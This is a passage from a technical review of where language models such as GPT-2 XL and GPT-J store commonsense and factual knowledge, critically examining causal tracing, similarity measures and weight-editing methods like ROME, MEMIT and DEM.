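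Restoring several layers at once can exaggerate a peak too. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of three, five and ten neighbouring MLP layers and got peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as when they summed the layers' separate effects. This may be because a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or because the layers do something together that none of them does alone. The problem could affect the comparison of 6.6 points with 1.6 in the work on facts, which used windows of about ten layers. Severing is less prone to it because it starts from a single restored hidden state.

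A third source of distortion is the use of probabilities. Suppose three layers each raise the score of "True" relative to "False" by 2, taking the difference from −3 to 3. If these are the only two options, the probability of "True" rises from 0.05 to 0.27, then 0.73, then 0.95. The middle layer's effect looks about twice as large as the others, although all three layers contributed equally. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that probabilities make maps too sharp for this reason, and recommends also using a measure closer to the raw scores.

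The choice of measure can change which token looks important. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subjects of factual prompts, MLP layers at the last subject token had 4.3 times the total effect of those at the middle subject tokens as measured by probability, but only 1.2 times as measured by the difference in scores.

The layer numbers in the table are approximate locations. A gap between layer 5 and layer 15 could be partly due to the choice of corruption, the choice of measure, or the length of the words. The loss of effect after severing the MLP layers is harder to attribute to these factors, though it was measured on the same noisy inputs.

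### What the untuned model knew

The traces come from fine-tuned models, so they may show where GPT-2 learned to judge plausibility during fine-tuning rather than where it already stored everyday knowledge. The seriousness of this problem depends partly on what the model knew before fine-tuning. Its accuracy of 51% at that stage suggests it knew almost nothing about plausibility, but the True/False format may have hidden what it knew.

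Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested untuned models by comparing the probabilities they gave to two whole sentences, instead of asking them for labels. GPT-2 XL preferred the possible event in 95% of pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". When the alternative was merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring a nanny instead of a nanny tutoring a boy, it preferred the likelier event in 74% of pairs. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

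Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found that explicit questions can fail to reveal a model's knowledge of plausibility, even in newer models with 7 billion parameters. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt that asked about plausibility. Yet the untuned versions of both gave the sentence describing the possible event a higher probability in at least 93% of the pairs with an impossible alternative. GPT-2 XL's failure with "True" and "False" is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge. A general preference for one label probably doesn't fully explain that failure, because accuracy rose only to 52.94% when Gupta and colleagues applied a standard correction for such preferences.

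However, PEP3k and 20Q are harder than the pairs about teachers and laptops. They include many events that are plausible but unusual, and the events to be ranked often share no words. Porada and colleagues scored these datasets with an untuned RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, using the probability of the subject and object given the verb. Its AUC was 0.56 on PEP3k and 0.57 on 20Q, where guessing gives 0.5. RoBERTa is a different model from GPT-2, but these low scores make it doubtful that a better format alone would have brought GPT-2 XL anywhere near 77%.

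GPT-2 XL is also smaller than the models in which Lepori and colleagues found reliable directions for plausibility. In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, their directions worked less well, and they were worse than sentence probability at telling probable events from inconceivable ones. The untuned model probably had a fair amount of everyday knowledge but no clear internal distinction between plausible and implausible events. Fine-tuning may have created that distinction.

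### What fine-tuning may have added

Fine-tuning could have done anything from merely teaching GPT-2 to express existing knowledge as "True" or "False" to teaching it which kinds of events count as plausible. Although GPT-2 XL went through the PEP3k set 20 times, the accuracy on held-out statements rules out simple memorization. However, PEP3k has only 150 verbs, so an average verb occurs in about eight of the 1,225 training statements, and the model could have learned that certain nouns and verbs tend to go with "True". One would expect early peaks at individual words whether the MLP layers had stored such tendencies or were retrieving older knowledge, such as that soil is porous.

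*Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (Da, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that fine-tuning mainly gives access to existing knowledge. Da and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, to complete everyday inferences such as what someone who falls ill will do next. After training on only 69 examples, three for each of 23 relations, the model produced completions that people accepted 75.7% of the time. Training on the full collection, drawn from a graph of 1.33 million triples, raised this to 86.4%. The 69 examples can't have contained the knowledge behind most of these completions, so it must have come from pretraining.

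Da and colleagues also compared the weights of a smaller T5 before and after fine-tuning. The key and value matrices of the attention layers changed more than the MLP weights. If fine-tuning affected GPT-2 in the same way, the MLP layers that Gupta and colleagues identified would contain mostly knowledge from pretraining. But small weight changes can have large effects on a task, so this comparison can't establish that the MLP layers hold mostly pretraining knowledge, even in T5.

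GPT-2 XL responded quite differently. People accepted 36.6% of its completions before fine-tuning, 40.1% after fine-tuning on the same 69 examples, and 72.5% after full training. A few examples therefore did not give access to much hidden knowledge in this model, which is the one Gupta and colleagues traced. It remains unclear how much the model learned from their 1,225 statements, because that is far more than 69 examples but far fewer than the full collection, and the task is different.

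*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) attached an answer component to each layer of BERT in turn and found that fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA improved the higher layers' answers more than the lower layers'. If fine-tuning mostly changes the higher layers, the peaks in GPT-2's early layers might reflect knowledge from its original training. But the larger gains don't show that the lower layers stayed the same, because a higher layer's answer also benefits from every change below it.

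For these reasons, the traces support only the claim that early MLP layers at the subject, verb and object help GPT-2 label events as plausible or implausible after it has learned to do so. They don't establish that commonsense knowledge sits in those layers. Gupta and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test larger models, which might have needed less fine-tuning.

An experimenter could test what fine-tuning added by putting the original weights back into the MLP layers around the peaks and leaving the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged. If accuracy stayed near 77%, those layers could not have learned much that was necessary for the judgments. The experimenter could also trace the untuned GPT-2 XL on the sentence pairs it already handles well, replacing "teacher" with "laptop" and measuring which clean states restore the model's preference for the possible event. This would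 not require asking the model for a label.

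## Tracing everyday inferences written as free text

Much everyday knowledge concerns what people will want, feel or do next. A model can give a plausibility judgment in one word, but it needs a phrase or a sentence to express this kind of knowledge. Huang and colleagues (2024) traced such inferences in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*. For example, the prompt "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to" has the target answer "live happily ever after". They conclude that encyclopedic facts are stored in particular MLP layers, while commonsense knowledge is scattered across the early and middle MLP layers and most attention layers. This would make attention more important for commonsense than the traces of plausibility judgments suggest. However, several features of the experiment could make any kind of knowledge look scattered.

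### Prompts from ATOMIC

The prompts come from CKEBench (Commonsense Knowledge Editing Benchmark), which Huang and colleagues built from a later version of ATOMIC. It has 15,600 samples and 23 relation types. Nine are the if-then relations from the original ATOMIC, such as what a person wants after an event. The other 14 include where an object belongs, what it can do and what could hinder an event. ATOMIC abbreviates its relations, so Huang and colleagues replaced each abbreviation with a phrase, such as "resulting in". They also filtered out blanks and stray symbols by hand. The prompts average 72 tokens and the answers 16.

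Each sample has only one target answer, although someone about to marry may equally want to write their vows or find a hotel for the guests. Some targets, such as "others want to to stop what they're doing", are also hard to match because of their wording.

### Replacing probability with similarity

Huang and colleagues call their method KLFT (Knowledge Localization for Free-Text). It keeps the clean, corrupted and restored runs of causal tracing, and adds noise to everything before the relation phrase, here "PersonX about to get married". Standard tracing would then measure the probability of a one-token answer. Since these answers have many tokens, KLFT instead lets the model write a continuation, and GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 8B each rate how similar it is to the target. The score of layer l is the average of the two ratings:

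P(l) = (S₁(l) + S₂(l)) / 2

Suppose the noise makes the model write "go home", and restoring a clean state in layer 6 changes this to "be happy together". If GPT-4 rates the similarity to "live happily ever after" at 0.8 and LLaMA-3 rates it at 0.6, layer 6 scores 0.7.

A model might also respond to who the person is rather than to the event. To remove such effects, Huang and colleagues replaced "PersonX" with several people's names and kept only the locations shared by all versions. These still included both MLP and attention layers. This is a sensible check on names, but it leaves the length of the prompt and the answer unchanged.

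Huang and colleagues then traced 100 samples for each relation, 2,300 in all, and treated the three highest-scoring layers for each sample as where the model stores that knowledge. The highest-scoring MLP layers were mainly early and middle ones, with some elsewhere, while the highest-scoring attention layers included most of those in the model. Based on this result, they built an editing method, DEM, that changes weights in both kinds of layer.

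### How chance could scatter the layers

Ranking layers by score always produces a top three, even if no layer matters. In a 32-layer model whose scores differed only by chance, each layer would make the top three in about 9 of every 100 samples, and the knowledge would look evenly scattered. The attention results look somewhat like this. Chance explains the MLP results less well, because it would not favour the early and middle layers. Counting top-three places also gives equal weight to a layer that restores nearly the whole answer and one that scores barely higher than its neighbours.

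The real differences between layers may well have been small, because the model may not have given the target answer even in the clean run. Unlike Meng and colleagues, Huang and colleagues don't report tracing only prompts that the model completes correctly. They also don't say which model they traced, but their editing experiments used GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. Before editing, these models scored only 14.5% and 18.7% on efficacy, which depends on GPT-4's rating of how closely the output matches the target. If the traced model did about as badly, restoring its clean states could raise the similarity only a little.

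Facts that a model has learned poorly can also give diffuse traces. In one example from Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL predicted that a person played the piano, seemingly because of the word "performing", and no group of MLP layers at the person's name was decisive.

Huang and colleagues don't mention restoring a window of layers, as Meng and colleagues and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* do. If they restored one layer's output at a time, that would shrink the differences further, and it can also miss layers that work together. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found that changing two attention heads or two MLP layers of GPT-2 small together could have a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects.

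The similarity score also adds noise. A small rise in the probability of "live" may leave the written text unchanged, while a slightly larger one changes the first word and therefore everything after it. An experimenter could avoid this by measuring the target's probability directly, as Yan and colleagues do for multi-token continuations by averaging the tokens' probabilities.

A simple average also has a weakness, because words that are easy to predict dilute the effect of the corruption. Suppose the four words of "live happily ever after" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.99 in the clean run, and 0.01, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.99 in the corrupted run. The average falls only from 0.56 to 0.53, because "ever after" is easy to predict from "live happily" whether or not anyone is getting married. The geometric mean, which Yan and colleagues mention as an alternative, falls from 0.34 to 0.21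 and would be more sensitive here. The one clear advantage of KLFT's score is that it gives credit for a paraphrase, which neither average would do.

### Long events give attention more to do

Some of the attention effects may come from combining information in the prompt rather than from retrieving stored knowledge. In "PersonX can tell PersonY that PersonY is being solipsist and insolent", the noise covers at least a dozen tokens, and an earlier version of the paper restored states only at the last one. A clean vector for "insolent" contains little about the event until attention layers add information from the other words. Restoring a clean attention output at that position therefore supplies information about who is accusing whom of what, which could help the model answer even if the attention weights stored nothing about how people react to insults.

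The names of companies and buildings are much shorter, so attention has less to combine. KLFT would probably find a larger role for attention with long descriptions of any kind, including encyclopedic ones.

### The contrast with facts

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between facts and commonsense with two prompts, one for the fact that Apple owns Beats Music and one for the everyday inference about the insolent person. But traces of the same fact can vary with its wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts. The trace pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for a sentence about finding it in a city, and layer 20 for one about an iconic structure. They tried only a few facts and present the result as exploratory, but it is enough to make a comparison of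 two prompts unconvincing.

Huang and colleagues rely on Meng and colleagues, who used a different method, for the general claim that facts occupy fixed MLP layers. Huang and colleagues report no count of top-three layers for a large set of facts. Such a count might also look scattered, because Hase and colleagues found that the peaks of individual facts in GPT-J vary widely. Meng and colleagues also found that attention was important at the end of the prompt, so finding it in a trace doesn't by itself distinguish commonsense from facts.

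The answer is also one word for the Beats Music fact but several for the everyday inference. Longer answers could involve more layers regardless of the kind of knowledge they express. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, provide some evidence for this using encyclopedic questions with three answers, such as three cities in a country. They traced Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct separately at each answer. When they added noise to the country's name, MLP outputs mattered in early layers at the name and in late layers at the last token, and attention mattered in the middle layers at the last token. When they added noise to the earlier answers instead, MLP outputs also mattered in early layers at those answers, and attention mattered in the middle and last layers.

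The earlier answers mattered about as much as the country, and the effects of both on probability peaked at around 0.55 or more. The models used the earlier answers partly to recall more cities and partly to avoid repeating one. A single score for the whole list would therefore mix several processes and involve more attention and MLP layers than a score for one city. This supports the objection only indirectly, because a sentence such as "live happily ever after" is not a list.

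*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) suggests that longer output can make causal traces less clear, but doesn't always. It compared models that answered directly with models that wrote out intermediate steps first. On comparison and sorting tasks, the models that answered directly had clear causal peaks in layers 1 to 7, while those that wrote out steps showed no clear pattern. On a task that required combining two relations, however, the model that wrote out steps did show a clear pattern.

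### Similarity between a layer's input and output

Huang and colleagues ran a second experiment to check these locations, with 1,150 facts and 1,150 everyday inferences. For each MLP and attention layer, they compared the vector that enters the layer with the one that leaves it, using cosine similarity. This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They also converted both vectors into rankings of the vocabulary and compared the top 50 tokens:

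overlap = number of tokens in both lists / 50

If the lists share 10 tokens, the overlap is 0.2. Huang and colleagues assume that a lower similarity means a larger contribution, so a layer with a similarity near zero has the greatest impact. But in discussing the results, they write that a similarity near zero means the layer is not very helpful for the final prediction. These readings lead to opposite conclusions:

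| Result | If near zero means great impact | If near zero means little help |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers, facts: well above zero in the middle, near zero elsewhere | Early and late layers matter most | Middle layers matter most |
| MLP layers, commonsense: near zero only in early and middle layers | Early and middle layers matter most | Later layers matter most |
| Attention layers, both kinds: near zero at most layers | Most layers matter for both | Few layers matter for either |

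Their conclusion about commonsense holds only under the first reading, but under that reading facts depend least on the middle MLP layers, which contradicts Meng and colleagues' traces. The second reading fits those traces but contradicts the conclusion about commonsense. Attention does not clearly separate the two kinds of knowledge under either reading. The first reading is probably the intended one, since it is the only one in the earlier version and DEM uses it to choose which layers to edit.

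Even if read consistently, the measure would be weak evidence of where knowledge is. Hidden states before and after a whole layer are usually very similar, because the layer only adds to the residual stream. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 95% in late layers. Values near zero therefore suggest that Huang and colleagues compared each layer's input with its output before the model adds that output to the stream.

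If the input is (10, 0) and the MLP output is (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0, but adding them changes the stream to (10, 1), which has a similarity of 0.995 to the input. A value near zero shows that the layer added something in a new direction, however small or useless. Random vectors would give much the same result. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Two random lists of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would share 0.05 tokens on average.

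Research on whole layers also gives reason for caution. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) compared the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output with the accuracy lost when that layer was removed from Pythia, Mistral or OLMo (*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*). Their ten datasets included tests of everyday knowledge such as PIQA and HellaSwag. The correlation was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value) and weak in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15). Layer 16 of OLMo barely changed the direction of its input, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. The researchers explain that later layers can amplify a small change.

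*Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) reports a stronger relationship. In four Llama and Mistral models, layers that changed the direction of their input more also had higher Fisher scores, which estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to a layer's weights. But the tasks were mathematics and programming, and a sensitive layer doesn't necessarily store the relevant knowledge. Cosine similarity may be a useful shortcut for choosing layers to train, but it can't confirm where a model stores commonsense knowledge.

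### Comparison with plausibility judgments

KLFT and the traces by Gupta and colleagues agree on one point, which is that early MLP layers matter for everyday knowledge. They differ on how far the relevant layers extend and on how prominent attention is. Since almost everything else about the two experiments differs as well, this isn't strong evidence that either is wrong:

| | Plausibility judgments | Free-text inferences |
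|---|---|---|
| Task | Label a complete statement | Write what follows from an event |
| Answer | "True" or "False" | 16 tokens on average |
| Model | GPT-2 Large and XL | Not stated |
| Fine-tuning | On similar statements | None mentioned |
| Noised text | One word of the triple at a time | The whole event |
| Prompts traced | Only those the model labelled correctly | No filter mentioned |
| Score | Probability of the correct label | Similarity rated by two language models |

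An experimenter could separate these causes by testing one untuned model on both facts and everyday knowledge, each with short and long answers. For instance, "yellow" could complete a sentence about the colour of lemons, and a full description could complete one about the Eiffel Tower. The noised text should be equally long in all four sets, the model should complete every prompt correctly in the clean run, and the score should be the probability of the target. If long answers scattered the trace for both kinds of knowledge, length would be the likely cause. If the trace looked more scattered for everyday knowledge than for facts even with one-word answers, Huang and colleagues' claim would have much better support.

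Models could also label the same everyday items, rewritten as statements, "True" or "False" before and after fine-tuning, to test the effects of the task and of training. An easier check would be to repeat the KLFT analysis after pairing each prompt with another prompt's target answer. If the top three layers were just as scattered with the wrong answers, the original pattern would be weak evidence about commonsense knowledge.

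## What weight edits show about location

Weight editing comes closer to testing storage than causal tracing does, because it changes the weights themselves. If changing a few MLP matrices corrects a model's belief that trees kick balls, those matrices may have stored the belief, or the edit may override a belief stored elsewhere. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at how edits work.

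### How MEMIT changes a memory

Meng and colleagues developed two editing methods for encyclopedic facts. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact in one MLP layer, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) changes thousands of facts at once across several MLP layers. Both treat the second weight matrix W of each edited layer as a linear memory that maps each key k to a value v, so that Wk ≈ v. The key is the activity inside the MLP layer at one token.

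Suppose a model labels "Trees kick balls" as "True", and an engineer wants it to answer "False". MEMIT first takes the hidden state at a chosen token, after the last layer it will edit, and adjusts that state by gradient descent until the model answers "False". It then changes the MLP weights in the layers being edited so that they produce this adjustment.

Within one layer, the weights should give the new values for the new keys without disturbing the old memories. MEMIT therefore looks for the W that minimizes

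sum over old memories of ‖Wk − v‖² + sum over new memories of ‖Wk − v‖²

Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and the columns of V₁ the new values. If the original weights W₀ already fit the old memories as well as possible, the best new weights are W₀ + Δ, where

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

R = V₁ − W₀K₁ is the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones. C₀ summarizes the old keys. The keys a model learned in training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ from the keys that a sample of text produces. They multiply this estimate by a constant that controls how strongly the edit preserves old memories.

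An edit works best when its key is distinctive, because C₀ shrinks the update when old memories use the key heavily. For example, suppose every vector is a single number, the key is 1, the layer's current output is 2, and the edit requires 7. The gap is 5, so Δ = 5 / (C₀ + 1). If the old memories hardly use this key, C₀ might be 0.25, which gives Δ = 4 and a new output of 6. If they use it heavily and C₀ is 4, Δ is only 1 and the output is 3.

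MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) to keep each layer's change small. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the required change to the hidden state, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest. If the hidden state has to change by 12, each layer contributes about 2. MEMIT recalculates the keys after each step because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

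Meng and colleagues used this method to insert 10,000 false facts into GPT-J. The false answer became more probable than the true one for 98.9% of the prompts and 88.6% of their paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits.

This is impressive engineering but limited evidence about storage. The equal shares are a design choice and don't reflect how training distributed the original fact. The least-squares formula also works for any matrix that maps input vectors to output vectors, whether or not the model used it as a memory.

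### Correcting plausibility judgments

Gupta and colleagues adapted MEMIT to commonsense knowledge as MEMIT-CSK. MEMIT edits at the last token of the subject, in a window of layers that ends at the tracing peak. They also tried editing at the verb and the object, and searched over several windows of three or five layers. They chose the settings that worked best on the statements used for tracing, then applied them unchanged to a larger set of 1,531 statements from PEP3k and 2,548 from 20Q. They edited the same fine-tuned models they had used in the tracing experiments.

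For comparison, they tried to repair the same errors by further fine-tuning. One version ran for a fixed time, which they had chosen on the smaller set. The other stopped at whatever point gave the highest F1 on the larger set itself, an advantage that the edits did not have. These are the F1 scores for GPT-2 XL on the larger set:

| Repair method | PEP3k | 20Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.47 | 75.77 |
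| Fine-tuning for a fixed time | 56.89 | 48.02 |
| Fine-tuning with early stopping | 80.93 | 77.36 |
| Edit at the subject | 84.72 | 86.46 |
| Edit at the verb | 91.90 | 79.03 |
| Edit at the object | 86.69 | 88.09 |

On PEP3k, the verb edits fixed 88% of the errors but made 7% of the correct labels wrong. Fine-tuning with early stopping fixed 51% of the errors and made 10% of the correct labels wrong. Fine-tuning for a fixed time fixed nearly all the errors, but it also made more than half of the correct labels wrong. The best word to edit differed between the datasets, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether one choice would work well in general.

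These F1 scores do not measure generalization, because both methods received the right labels for the statements the model had got wrong. They also compare methods rather than locations. MEMIT-CSK changes only a few matrices and explicitly protects old memories, and either feature could explain why it made fewer correct labels wrong than fine-tuning did. Testing the role of location would require applying the same kind of edit to late MLP layers and to attention layers, and Gupta and colleagues report neither.

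### Edits that depend on the exact word

Gupta and colleagues tested generalization on a separate set of statements that both GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL had mislabelled, and GPT-3 wrote variations of them. For "Soil absorbs oil", a paraphrase is "Ground takes in oil", and a reasoning statement is "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil".

The verb edits on PEP3k corrected 88% of the original statements in this collection, but accuracy rose only from 34% to 37% on the paraphrases and stayed at 31% on the reasoning statements. Fine-tuning with early stopping corrected only 40% of the original statements but reached 40% accuracy on the paraphrases and 56% on the reasoning statements. The right label for a reasoning statement is always "True", so a general shift towards "True" could explain part of fine-tuning's lead on those statements. Object edits on 20Q generalized somewhat better than the verb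 edits, raising accuracy from 34% to 48% on the paraphrases and from 39% to 42% on the reasoning statements.

The results for synonyms suggest why the edits carried over so poorly. Gupta and colleagues replaced one word of each statement at a time with a word of similar meaning, so that the right label stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of these variants from PEP3k that GPT-2 XL labelled correctly:

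| Edited word | New subject | New verb | New object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 | 23 |
| Subject | 28 | 57 | 59 |
| Verb | 57 | 34 | 71 |
| Object | 58 | 54 | 28 |

Each edit carried over fairly well when one of the other two words changed, and poorly when the edited word itself changed. For example, an edit at "kick" that corrects "Trees kick balls" would probably also correct "Trees kick spheres", but not "Trees strike balls". This makes sense because MEMIT stores the new value under the key for the edited word, and a synonym produces a different key. But trees striking balls is implausible for the same reason as trees kicking them, so the edits seem to have attached a label to a particular word in context without changing much of the model's knowledge of trees.

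The edits also affected statements they should have left alone. Because the object comes after the verb, "Soil absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs fire" have the same key at "absorbs", and a verb edit adds the same vector to both. Only later computation can distinguish the two statements. After the verb edits on PEP3k, only 57% of the statements with a different object kept their earlier label, though some of the changes may have been improvements, since the earlier label wasn't always right. An edit at the object can in principle reflect the whole event. This helped on 20Q, where 92% of such statements kept their label, but hardly at all on PEP3k, where 58% did.

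Gupta and colleagues then traced the corrected statements again. After the verb edits, the AIE at the last verb token was 0.468, compared with 0.200 after fine-tuning with early stopping. They take this to confirm that tracing and editing identify the same places. However, MEMIT-CSK had just written a vector at that token to change the label. Adding noise to the verb disrupts the key for this vector, and restoring the clean state brings the vector back. A successful edit should therefore produce a high AIE wherever it is made, even if the model had stored nothing relevant there before.

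### The best layers were not always at the peak

In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Large, the best layers for object edits came before the tracing peak. If the peak marked the weights that store a judgment, editing there should have worked best. In GPT-2 XL, the trace on PEP3k peaked at layer 12, so MEMIT's rule would have selected layers 8 to 12, but the best edits changed layers 3 to 5. In GPT-2 Large, the object trace also peaked at layer 12, and the best window was layers 1 to 5. Gupta and colleagues had included such early windows in the search only because the object trace had a small extra peak at its start.

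The trace could still be right despite the mismatch, since the hidden state at layer 12 includes whatever layers 3 to 5 have added. But in that case the peak shows where useful information has accumulated, not which weights produced it. For the subject and the verb, which both peaked at layer 5, the best layers were close to the peak (layers 1 to 5 and 6 to 8, respectively). Even there, the final choice came from trying several windows and keeping the one with the highest F1.

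### Editing attention and MLP weights together

MEMIT-CSK changes only MLP weights, so its success can't show whether editing attention weights would have worked as well. Huang and colleagues edited both kinds of weights in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*. Their method, DEM, uses cosine similarity to select layers for each prompt. It then applies MEMIT's least-squares formula to the second matrix of the selected MLP layers and the output matrix WO of the selected attention layers.

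An ablation study tested DEM on GPT-J with everyday inferences from CKEBench, then switched off one component at a time. Both scores in the table rely on GPT-4's similarity ratings, and the commonsense score uses variations of the prompts.

| Version | Efficacy | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| Full DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| Without attention edits | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| Without MLP edits | 18.8 | 9.3 |
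| Without layer selection for each prompt | 57.6 | 31.5 |

Efficacy fell by 41.5 points without the MLP edits and by 1.8 points without the attention edits. Attention edits alone improved on the unedited model by only 4.3 points. Huang and colleagues conclude from the 1.8-point drop that attention is "crucial" for editing commonsense knowledge, but their results support nearly the opposite conclusion. A difference that small in a language model's similarity ratings may not be reliable. Selecting layers for each prompt mattered more than editing attention, especially for the commonsense score.

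The failure of attention edits is weaker evidence about where GPT-J stores everyday knowledge. In the attention layers, DEM changes only the output matrix WO and leaves the query, key and value matrices unchanged. If a head turned "soil" into "oil" through the product WV·WO, changing WO alone might be an awkward way to alter the association. The input to WO also mixes information from several tokens in proportions that depend on the context, which could make it a less stable key than the input to the second MLP matrix. And because DEM computes the attention and MLP changes together, the attention layers may have received only part of the change needed to produce the answer. DEM does establish that this kind of edit works far better in MLP layers, for everyday inferences as well as for facts.

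### Edit success and tracing for individual facts

Researchers have studied the link between editing and storage much more closely for encyclopedic facts than for commonsense knowledge. Hase and colleagues asked whether ROME works best in the layers where tracing locates a fact. They edited each of 652 facts at nine layers of GPT-J. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. For example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.91 would score 0.81 / 0.90, or 90%.

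At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing may have had little left to explain in the ROME results. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably came from failures at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing still explained at most a further 3.2%. The relationship with tracing was strongest when the edit had to make the model give the right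 answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

The high success rates make it hard to infer where a fact is stored from where an edit works. If an edit works at both layer 5 and layer 25, its success at layer 5 can't show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact although only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

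Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, reached a compatible result by using a variant of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. In GPT-2 XL, the single layer scored 98.7% on the CounterFact dataset, against 100% for the best layer per fact. The gap was larger on a dataset of biographies, at 82.6% against 89.0%. Good layers were similar across datasets but differed between models.

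The success of an edit seems to depend more on the model's general structure than on where the model stored the fact, because the best layer varies less from fact to fact than one might expect if storage location mattered most. This doesn't show that all facts are in the same layer, because several layers often did equally well. In LLaMA2-7B, even randomly chosen layers scored 95.8% on one dataset, compared with 96.3% for a layer that Datta and colleagues selected using the model's gradients. The choice mattered more in GPT-2 XL, where random layers scored 85.4% and the selected layer scored 98.5%.

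Tracing can evidently help find layers that are good for editing in general, even if it can't find the right layer for a particular fact. Datta and colleagues found that choosing layers by tracing worked better than choosing them at random, and their gradient method improved on tracing by only about 2% on average in GPT-2 XL.

### Old answers that survive an edit

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that edited models often return to their old answers, which should not happen if the edit replaced the stored fact. For example, after an edit that changes the president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, a model may complete "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name. But if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before that prompt, the model may answer Biden again.

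In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT edits worked perfectly on the plain prompts. When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came before the prompt, the model gave the old answer 53% of the time. With two newer editing methods, it did so more than 70% of the time. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues selected test cases that showed it.

They trace the old answers partly to attention heads in later layers. In the model edited with ROME, setting the outputs of the most prominent heads to zero lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. They conclude that these heads, and particular directions in their output matrices, encode the original knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the heads copy the old answer from the text added before the prompt, since that text names or describes it. Testing the same heads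 with a third name in the added text would help separate copying from recall.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoided this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits. It sets selected weights in an edited MLP matrix to zero, and they trained it to restore the original answers while removing few weights. They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, removing 10% of the layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the new one again in 82% of cases. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%.

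A single mask could not contain the original answers to 1,700 unseen prompts, so the information behind most of those answers must have survived editing. It may have survived in the edited matrix itself rather than in other layers, because ROME only adds a small change to the original weights.

To see how the edits worked, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer raised the score of an answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited MLP layer's contribution about 35 times as large as normal. Later attention layers then contributed much more to the new answer, while later MLP layers behaved much as before. The mask removed most of this extra attention, and using it during editing cut ROME's success from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress facts by drawing attention to a very strong signal, rather than overwriting them.

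Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found a similar role for attention in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. After a successful edit, attention in the middle and later layers did the most to promote the new answer. They also found that MLP and attention layers together suppressed the old answer, which differs from what Holmov and colleagues found.

ROME changes only an MLP matrix, so the new information in a ROME edit is there, and this pattern is not evidence that attention stores the new fact. Cao and colleagues also found a similar pattern when they changed no weights and gave the model the new fact in its prompt. The pattern therefore reflects how new information reaches the output, wherever it comes from. It also fits Meng and colleagues' account of ordinary recall, in which later attention layers copy what MLP layers have added at the subject.

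### What a successful edit can still show

All the experiments by Hase, Datta, Xie, Holmov, Cao and their colleagues concern encyclopedic facts, and Hase and colleagues caution that other forms of knowledge may behave differently. MEMIT-CSK's object edits give some reason to expect the same gap between tracing and editing for plausibility judgments, but this evidence comes from comparing averages in two related models, not from testing individual statements.

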